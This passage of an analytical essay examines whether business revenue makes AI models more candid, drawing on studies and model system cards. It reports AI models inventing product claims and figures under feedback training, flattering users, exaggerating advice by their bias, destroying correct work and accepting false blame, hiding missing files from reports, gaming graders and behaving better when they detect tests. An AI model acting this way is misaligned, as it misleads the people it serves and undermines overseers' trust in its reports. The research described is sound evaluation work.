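Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two rounds the original and trained models had the same rate of misleading pitches, 2.54%, so the whole increase came from the other round. El and Zou got better evidence from a second audience, defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. With that audience, text feedback raised Llama's rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every round showed an increase. The average rate of misleading pitches rose for every combination of audience, model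 and method, though sometimes by very little.

Results for the other tasks varied more. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests after text feedback, and the share containing figures absent from the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. In one case, the model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Llama also won more contests after the same training, but its share of posts with such figures fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. For the election task, the abstract reports Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't rise on average.

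El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred Llama's text-feedback version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This suggests that real shoppers and simulated ones had similar general taste in pitches, but it doesn't show that people were rewarding deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so even if all of them had won, they could account for only about 1.3 points of the six-point gain. A retailer could probably remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales if it checked for them.

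Neither the real nor the simulated participants bought anything, so nobody could discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it, or leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem. Their experiment shows what a seller's training can reward before customers learn the truth.

### Advice from an interested party

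Customers may also protect themselves by giving less weight to what a seller's assistant tells them. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this kind of situation in a 1982 model of "cheap talk," meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the listener can't verify.

Suppose the right laptop for a shopper could cost anything from $500 to $1,500, with every price equally likely. After asking a few questions, the retailer's assistant can identify the right price, but the shopper still doesn't know it. The retailer wants the shopper to spend $120 more than that. If shoppers believed the assistant's figure, it would add $120 to the right price. Shoppers who realized this would subtract $120, so the assistant would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

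The assistant can still credibly sort shoppers into broad categories, calling a shopper's needs "basic" if the right price is below $760 and "advanced" if it is above. A shopper who hears "basic" spends $630, the middle of that range, and one who hears "advanced" spends $1,130. If the right price is exactly $760, the retailer wants the shopper to spend $880, which is $250 from either amount, so the assistant gains nothing by switching labels. At any other price, switching would move the shopper's spending further from the amount the retailer wants.

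Each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which limits how many can fit:

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

N is the maximum number of categories, b is the bias as a fraction of the whole range, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a $120 bias on a $1,000 range, b is 0.12 and N is 2. With a $10 bias, the assistant could use up to seven categories. With a bias of $250 or more, there is only one category, so nothing the assistant says is informative.

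Exaggeration benefits the retailer only when shoppers don't allow for it. Shoppers who allow for it spend $1,000 on average, the same as if the retailer had told them the truth, but they miss the right price by an average of $154. By the model's measure, the retailer is worse off too, because many shoppers end up further from the amount it wanted them to spend. It would do better if it could prove that its assistant was honest.

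In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the adviser's role. They gave each model a true number between 0 and 1, a bias, and a rule for scoring the listener's response. The model then sent a short message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages across all versions of the test and estimated how much of the uncertainty about the true number each set of messages could remove. The table converts the biases to dollars in the laptop example.

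| Seller's bias | Categories possible in theory | Information revealed in theory, at most | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | No limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| $10 | 7 | 52.9% | 96.0% |
| $40 | 4 | 32.7% | 90.7% |
| $80 | 3 | 22.1% | 85.2% |
| $120 | 2 | 18.3% | 81.5% |

The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often. The other models revealed less as the bias grew, which matches the theory, but they still revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times more than the theory's predicted maximum. Telling the models to be honest produced much the same result as telling them to maximize their own payoff.

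However, the models weren't candid. They typically added their bias to the true number. In the laptop example, an assistant that knew the right price was $1,000 would say $1,120. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured information with a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so it could subtract the exaggeration. A shopper who didn't know about the bias would overspend by $120.

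Some of the models were able to be vaguer. When the researchers told them how many categories the theory allowed, the four models that reason at length before answering stated a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. But using categories usually lowered the adviser's score, because the program could already correct for the exaggeration. So the test can't show whether models would become vague if doing so raised their score.

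### When customers can punish deception

The usual reply is that deceived customers leave, complain or sue, so a business has reason to be candid with them too. Whether this works depends on how often they find out and how much the seller then loses. Deception pays if:

(1 − d) × G > d × L

Whether deceiving a customer is profitable depends on the profit from the extra sale, the chance that the customer discovers the deception, and what the seller loses if that happens. Suppose a false claim wins a retailer a sale worth $10 in profit. A customer who finds out returns the product and shops elsewhere, so the retailer loses the $10 and another $50 in handling costs and future profit. The claim is profitable only if fewer than one in six customers find out.

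Lying about whether a case is silicone is risky for the seller, since anybody who touches it can tell. Falsely claiming that a battery will last five years is safer, because few buyers will remember the promise when the battery fails, and fewer will connect it to a conversation with a chatbot. Customers have the most power when they discover faults quickly, buy often and can easily switch. Public reviews also help, because one disappointed buyer can warn many others.

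Lawsuits are most useful when one person loses a lot or a regulator can act for many people who each lose a little. US law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and El and Zou argue that the invented silicone claim could be illegal. A chatbot's written promises may be easier to prove than a salesperson's spoken remarks. But no one will sue over a watch case alone, and "high-quality materials" is too vague to disprove easily.

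These remedies do little about flattery. A shopper who hears that an expensive jacket looks wonderful may never feel deceived and may return to buy more. The remedies are also weak when the person misled isn't a customer. A candidate or an influencer can gain from a false statement that mostly harms the public, and voters have no equivalent of a refund.

### Candor and obedience

Even inside a company, a buyer may want an assistant that does as it is told. Such an assistant can still be candid, because candor concerns what it tells people rather than what it does. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks for a 30% discount on all headphones. One model costs the retailer $80 and sells for $100, so the discount would lose $10 on every pair of that model. A candid assistant would point out the loss, and it can still change the prices if the manager wants.

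The manager may have reasons for not wanting to hear the objection. The discount might be meant to attract shoppers. If the assistant is updating 2,000 prices and stops to question 5% of them, somebody has to answer 100 questions. The retailer could have the assistant make routine changes and list its concerns afterward, interrupting only for expensive or irreversible mistakes. That preserves most of the candor and takes much less time, but the retailer has to decide that it wants the list.

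Obeying one party can also mean withholding information from another. The retailer may ask the assistant not to tell shoppers that a sale starts on Friday. An employee may ask it to leave the headphone losses out of a report to head office, and an assistant that simply obeys that request fails the company that pays for it.

According to Millward, Nadella said in October that corporate customers were increasingly concerned with cost, reliability and security, but a merely obedient assistant could satisfy all three concerns.

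One version of Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment tested obedience by telling the models to expect two more categories than the theory allows, which made the instruction impossible to satisfy. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode it to any notable degree, giving a category from the correct set in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 stated correct categories in 65% to 80% of messages when given the right number, but in at most 2% when given the wrong one, instead producing labels such as "Interval 9." The researchers can't tell whether it detected the error and complied anyway or never detected it. A business could include similarly impossible instructions in its own tests and count how often the assistant mentions the problem before doing the work.

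## Whether business revenue makes assistants more candid

Some businesses want a candid assistant, some want a persuasive one, and many can't tell which they have bought. Dario Amodei argues that a developer is still better off depending on businesses for revenue than on consumers. His argument is mainly about what a developer has to do to earn money, so it could be right even if few businesses ask for candor.

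### Amodei's argument

Amodei has made this case in several interviews. At Davos in January 2026, he told The Wall Street Journal that "it's very hard to fight your own business incentives," so a company should choose a business where it has less need to fight them (transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*). Amodei worries that consumer AI forces companies to maximize engagement. He said Anthropic doesn't have to make money from a billion free users or fight a "death race" with a rival for their attention. Anthropic used the same reasoning a few weeks later to explain why Claude has no ads.

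In June, Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that businesses will work for years with a supplier that keeps its promises, which suits a company that wants to release AI safely. He acknowledged that Anthropic still faces conflicts between its business and its values, but thinks it faces far fewer than it otherwise would.

Dario Amodei made his most specific claim about assistants in December 2025, two days after Altman's "code red" memo. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said it was surprising "how different the personality and capabilities of the models are" when a company builds for businesses instead of consumers, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic ‘Doesn’t Do Code Reds’*. The article gives no example of a difference in personality, so a model built for businesses might disagree with its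 users more, or it might only have a drier tone.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he estimated at DealBook that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. But he has also made admissions that don't help his case. At Davos, he said that Anthropic's tests had found sycophancy, deception and blackmail, and that all models show these behaviors. Selling to businesses may also leave a developer under pressure to grow, even if it doesn't have to compete for attention. In February, Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

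In Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called Amodei's Davos comments "elitist" and "undemocratic." He complained that critics who focus on business customers do little to make AI widely available. That may be fair, but it doesn't address the point about incentives. Alex Heath, who writes the Sources newsletter, noted that OpenAI and Google are also pursuing business customers. If Amodei is right, their assistants should become more candid as their business revenue grows.

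The argument has two weak points. First, Amodei told Chang that "enterprise" includes most uses of AI in education, but when a school buys a homework helper, the students use it, and they might rate a flattering tutor just as highly as consumers would. Second, the argument depends on business customers leaving when a model disappoints them. At DealBook, Amodei said switching models is harder than it looks, even for companies that use an API. He told Chang that Anthropic has never relied on this, but a developer has less to fear from disappointing customers who can't easily leave.

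### A developer with two markets

A simple formula shows when business customers would restrain flattery and when they wouldn't. The numbers are invented for illustration. A developer serves both markets and chooses how much its assistant flatters people, s, where zero means not at all. Flattery changes its profit by:

c(as − ks²/2) − bds

Here c and b are the shares of revenue that come from consumers and businesses. Consumers like a little flattery, and a measures how strongly they reward it. They tire of it as it increases, and k measures how fast. Flattery costs businesses money, and d measures how much of their spending the developer loses as a result. The most profitable amount of flattery is:

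s = (a − d × b/c) / k

If this is negative, the developer does best with no flattery. The table uses a = 0.6, k = 1 and d = 0.3, except in the third column, where d is 0.1 because businesses notice only a third of the damage.

| Consumer share of revenue | One version for everybody | One version, but businesses notice a third of the damage | Separate consumer version | Separate business version |
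|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the formula, if a company gives all users the same version of its assistant, flattery falls as businesses' share of revenue grows, and reaches zero when that share is two-thirds. OpenAI's business share rose from about 37% to about 50% in one quarter of 2026, which would cut flattery in the formula from 0.42 to 0.3. Anthropic probably gets at least three-quarters of its revenue from businesses, so its flattery in the formula would be zero.

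Businesses have much less influence if they don't notice the damage. At an even split, flattery falls only from 0.6 to 0.5 if they notice a third of the damage. The contract reviewers described earlier show how easily a company could notice even less.

If the developer offers separate versions, business customers have no effect on what consumers get. Businesses get a candid assistant, and consumers get the same 0.6 they would if the developer had no business customers. Separating the versions is also more profitable. At an even revenue split, the developer earns 0.0225 from flattery with one version and 0.09 with two, before the cost of maintaining them. The gain from separating is close to its highest when revenue is about evenly divided, as OpenAI's now is. Business revenue could therefore grow enough to make a shared assistant more candid while also giving the developer a stronger reason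 to separate the versions.

### How much the products share

Consumers and businesses often use the same underlying models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 for ChatGPT Work, its coding agent Codex and the API. A year earlier, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had described two main kinds of business product: ChatGPT itself, which companies buy for their teams, and the API (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

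Two assistants that run on the same model can behave quite differently. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery before it replaced the model. A business that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it may get neither the flattery nor the correction. ChatGPT's personality settings and its memory of the user can add to the difference.

A developer could therefore come close to having two versions without training two models, by changing only the system prompt, the text that goes before each conversation. But OpenAI has found that changing the system prompt has less effect than further training. If business demand led a developer to train sycophancy out of the shared model, consumers would probably get part of the benefit regardless of the system prompt. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that part is.

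Amodei's remark about personality complicates his argument. If a model built for businesses has a different personality, a company that serves both markets has a reason to offer both personalities, and its consumers would gain little from its business customers. Anthropic seems to separate its products less, since individuals and companies can use the same Claude models.

Even so, Claude is much more sycophantic on some subjects than on others. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

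The study can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT flatters people more, because Anthropic graded its own assistant and there is no comparable figure for ChatGPT. It does suggest a limit on how much business customers' demand for candor can help other users. A company that tests Claude on contracts has no reason to test it on quarrels between spouses, and no business customer would complain if Claude were less candid about them. Training a model to defend its reading of a contract clause may not make it more candid about a user's account of an argument at home.

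### Comparing developers

If business revenue makes assistants more candid, Claude should be more candid than ChatGPT. But the results of sycophancy tests depend heavily on what the tests count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found two tests that gave Google's Gemini opposite rankings. SycEval, which measures how models respond when a user disputes a factual answer, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model. ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate users and accept their framing when giving advice, ranked it the least sycophantic. Amodei calls Google a consumer-focused company, so his supporters could cite SycEval and his critics could cite ELEPHANT.

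Most of the research covers only part of the problem. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with models that openly agree with a verifiable mistake, and only one dealt with models that quietly lower their standards to suit the user. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem. The experts agreed that unwarranted praise counts as sycophancy, but were divided over whether softened feedback and avoiding criticism do. Either could badly serve a user whose business plan is about to fail.

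Two tests from 2026 compare recent models on behavior that matters at work. In the more thorough one, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks involving correct work that the agent had either done itself or taken over. The agent then saw a false claim, in a message or file, that this work had caused a problem. It had good evidence that the work was right but couldn't get the facts needed to confirm it, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more information. The researchers then replayed a fixed set of events to check whether anything had broken.

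In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, recognized that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would cut off secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway. Three other models left the certificate in place and asked that the provider check it.

The table shows eight of the 14 models. An agent can damage the work or accept the blame without doing the other.

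| Model | Developer | Damaged correct work | Accepted the blame at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 19.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.8% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Alibaba | 60.0% | 68.7% |

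Anthropic's models did much better than OpenAI's, which fits Amodei's argument. But Alibaba made both the second-best model in the table and the worst, with two others in between at 37.7% and 54.3%. Alibaba's models differ in size and age, and the gap between its best and worst is wider than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's sources of revenue can't explain a difference that large among its own models.

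The setup may also have favored Claude. A Claude model wrote the tasks, and the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. To test the software's effect, Mao and colleagues ran three of the other models in different programs. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 43.1% of runs in OpenCode, compared with 27.3% in Claude Code, while MiniMax M3's rate fell from 41.7% in Claude Code to 30.0% in Hermes. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in OpenAI's own Codex, at 49.9%. So unfamiliar software doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's poor result, but Claude might have done worse outside Claude Code, where the researchers didn't test it.

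These shifts also mean that a business and a consumer could use the same Grok model in different programs and get noticeably different behavior under pressure.

The other test, BullshitBench, contains 100 nonsensical prompts on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. A panel of three judges decides whether the model pushes back or plays along. A post on DEV Community reports that in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 clearly pushed back about 95% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 45%. Giving GPT-5.5 the most time to reason raised its score only to about 47%.

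Both tests suggest that Claude resisted false premises at work better than OpenAI's models did in mid-2026, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it flattered consumers less. The 54-model survey by Conlon and Schwardmann, which did cover personal choices about money, found that models on average leaned toward the user about as much as an ordinary chatbot does.

Businesses can also fix some of these problems themselves. Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work unless they could cite new, checkable evidence. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, this cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. A company that adds such a rule has less reason to demand a better model from OpenAI, and the rule doesn't help people who use ChatGPT at home.

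### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out

OpenAI advertises its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as "a new standard for professional work." But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, they failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this kind of failure under the name "Blocker Deception." The company also reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

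Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's expenses from 12 monthly files, but the August file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and doesn't mention August, the report will look complete, and the manager might well give it a thumbs-up. The company would find out only when somebody noticed that the total was too low.

Business customers should care most about this kind of failure, and it got worse in models that OpenAI designed for professional work. It isn't strong evidence against Amodei, though. OpenAI's business revenue had only just caught up with its consumer revenue, and the company must have made many of its training decisions before then. Customers had also had no chance to react.

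An assistant can learn to make these omissions even if its developer stops using consumer ratings altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. A grader that sees only the finished report can reward an agent for hiding the missing file, just as an unsuspecting manager would. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to hide failures from simulated users in much the same way.

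OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A business that builds its own agent on the API may have to write similar instructions, and would first have to know that it needed them. The true rate of omissions could also be higher than the tests suggest, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in actual use. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card reports that Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

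Altman promised a different improvement, writing that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. He could have meant that they should follow instructions better or be more pleasant. If he meant the second, OpenAI was responding, in a product for professionals, to the same demand for warmth it had faced from consumers after GPT-5.

### Other reasons developers differ

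Anthropic and OpenAI differ in many ways besides their revenue, and any of these could explain why Claude did better in the two tests. Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022. Amodei told the Journal that Anthropic's revenue rose from zero to about $100 million in 2023, so the company was measuring sycophancy before it had any business customers.

Amodei's own account suggests that the founders' concern for honesty could explain both why Anthropic chose business customers and why it trained Claude to be more candid. He told Chang that Anthropic began with its values and then looked for a business compatible with them. If so, business revenue and candor would go together even if the customers had no influence on the training. The revenue could still matter later, by making it easier for the company to keep its original priorities.

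Published rules for model behavior seem to have less effect by themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattery when the company released HH. The rule became more useful once OpenAI tested for sycophancy and used the results in training.

Public criticism probably did more than business revenue. OpenAI greatly reduced sycophancy with GPT-5, after users had ridiculed HH and while the company still depended mainly on consumers, so a developer can evidently reduce flattery a great deal without first finding new customers. Criticism may also have made the company more forthcoming. Willison called OpenAI's first post explaining the rollback "relatively thin," and three days after that post the company published a much fuller explanation.

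Lawsuits and investigations, such as the one behind the 42-state subpoena, give a consumer company a financial reason to flatter users less. Suppose the expected cost of such cases reduces the reward for flattering consumers by 0.2, so *a* in the earlier formula falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Flattery in a separate consumer version would then also fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Business customers can't bring about that reduction, because they influence only the product they share with consumers. But legal pressure works best against harm serious enough to justify a case, and few people will sue over excessive praise for a business plan.

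OpenAI's shift toward business revenue offers a better test of Amodei's argument than another comparison with Anthropic would, because researchers would be comparing a company with itself. They could put the same personal and work questions to each new version of ChatGPT, and to the same model through the API, as the share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from businesses changes. If Amodei is right, sycophancy should fall in both as that share grows. If OpenAI is treating its consumer and business markets separately, sycophancy should fall in the API and stay the same in ChatGPT. Researchers would still have to account for new laws and training methods.
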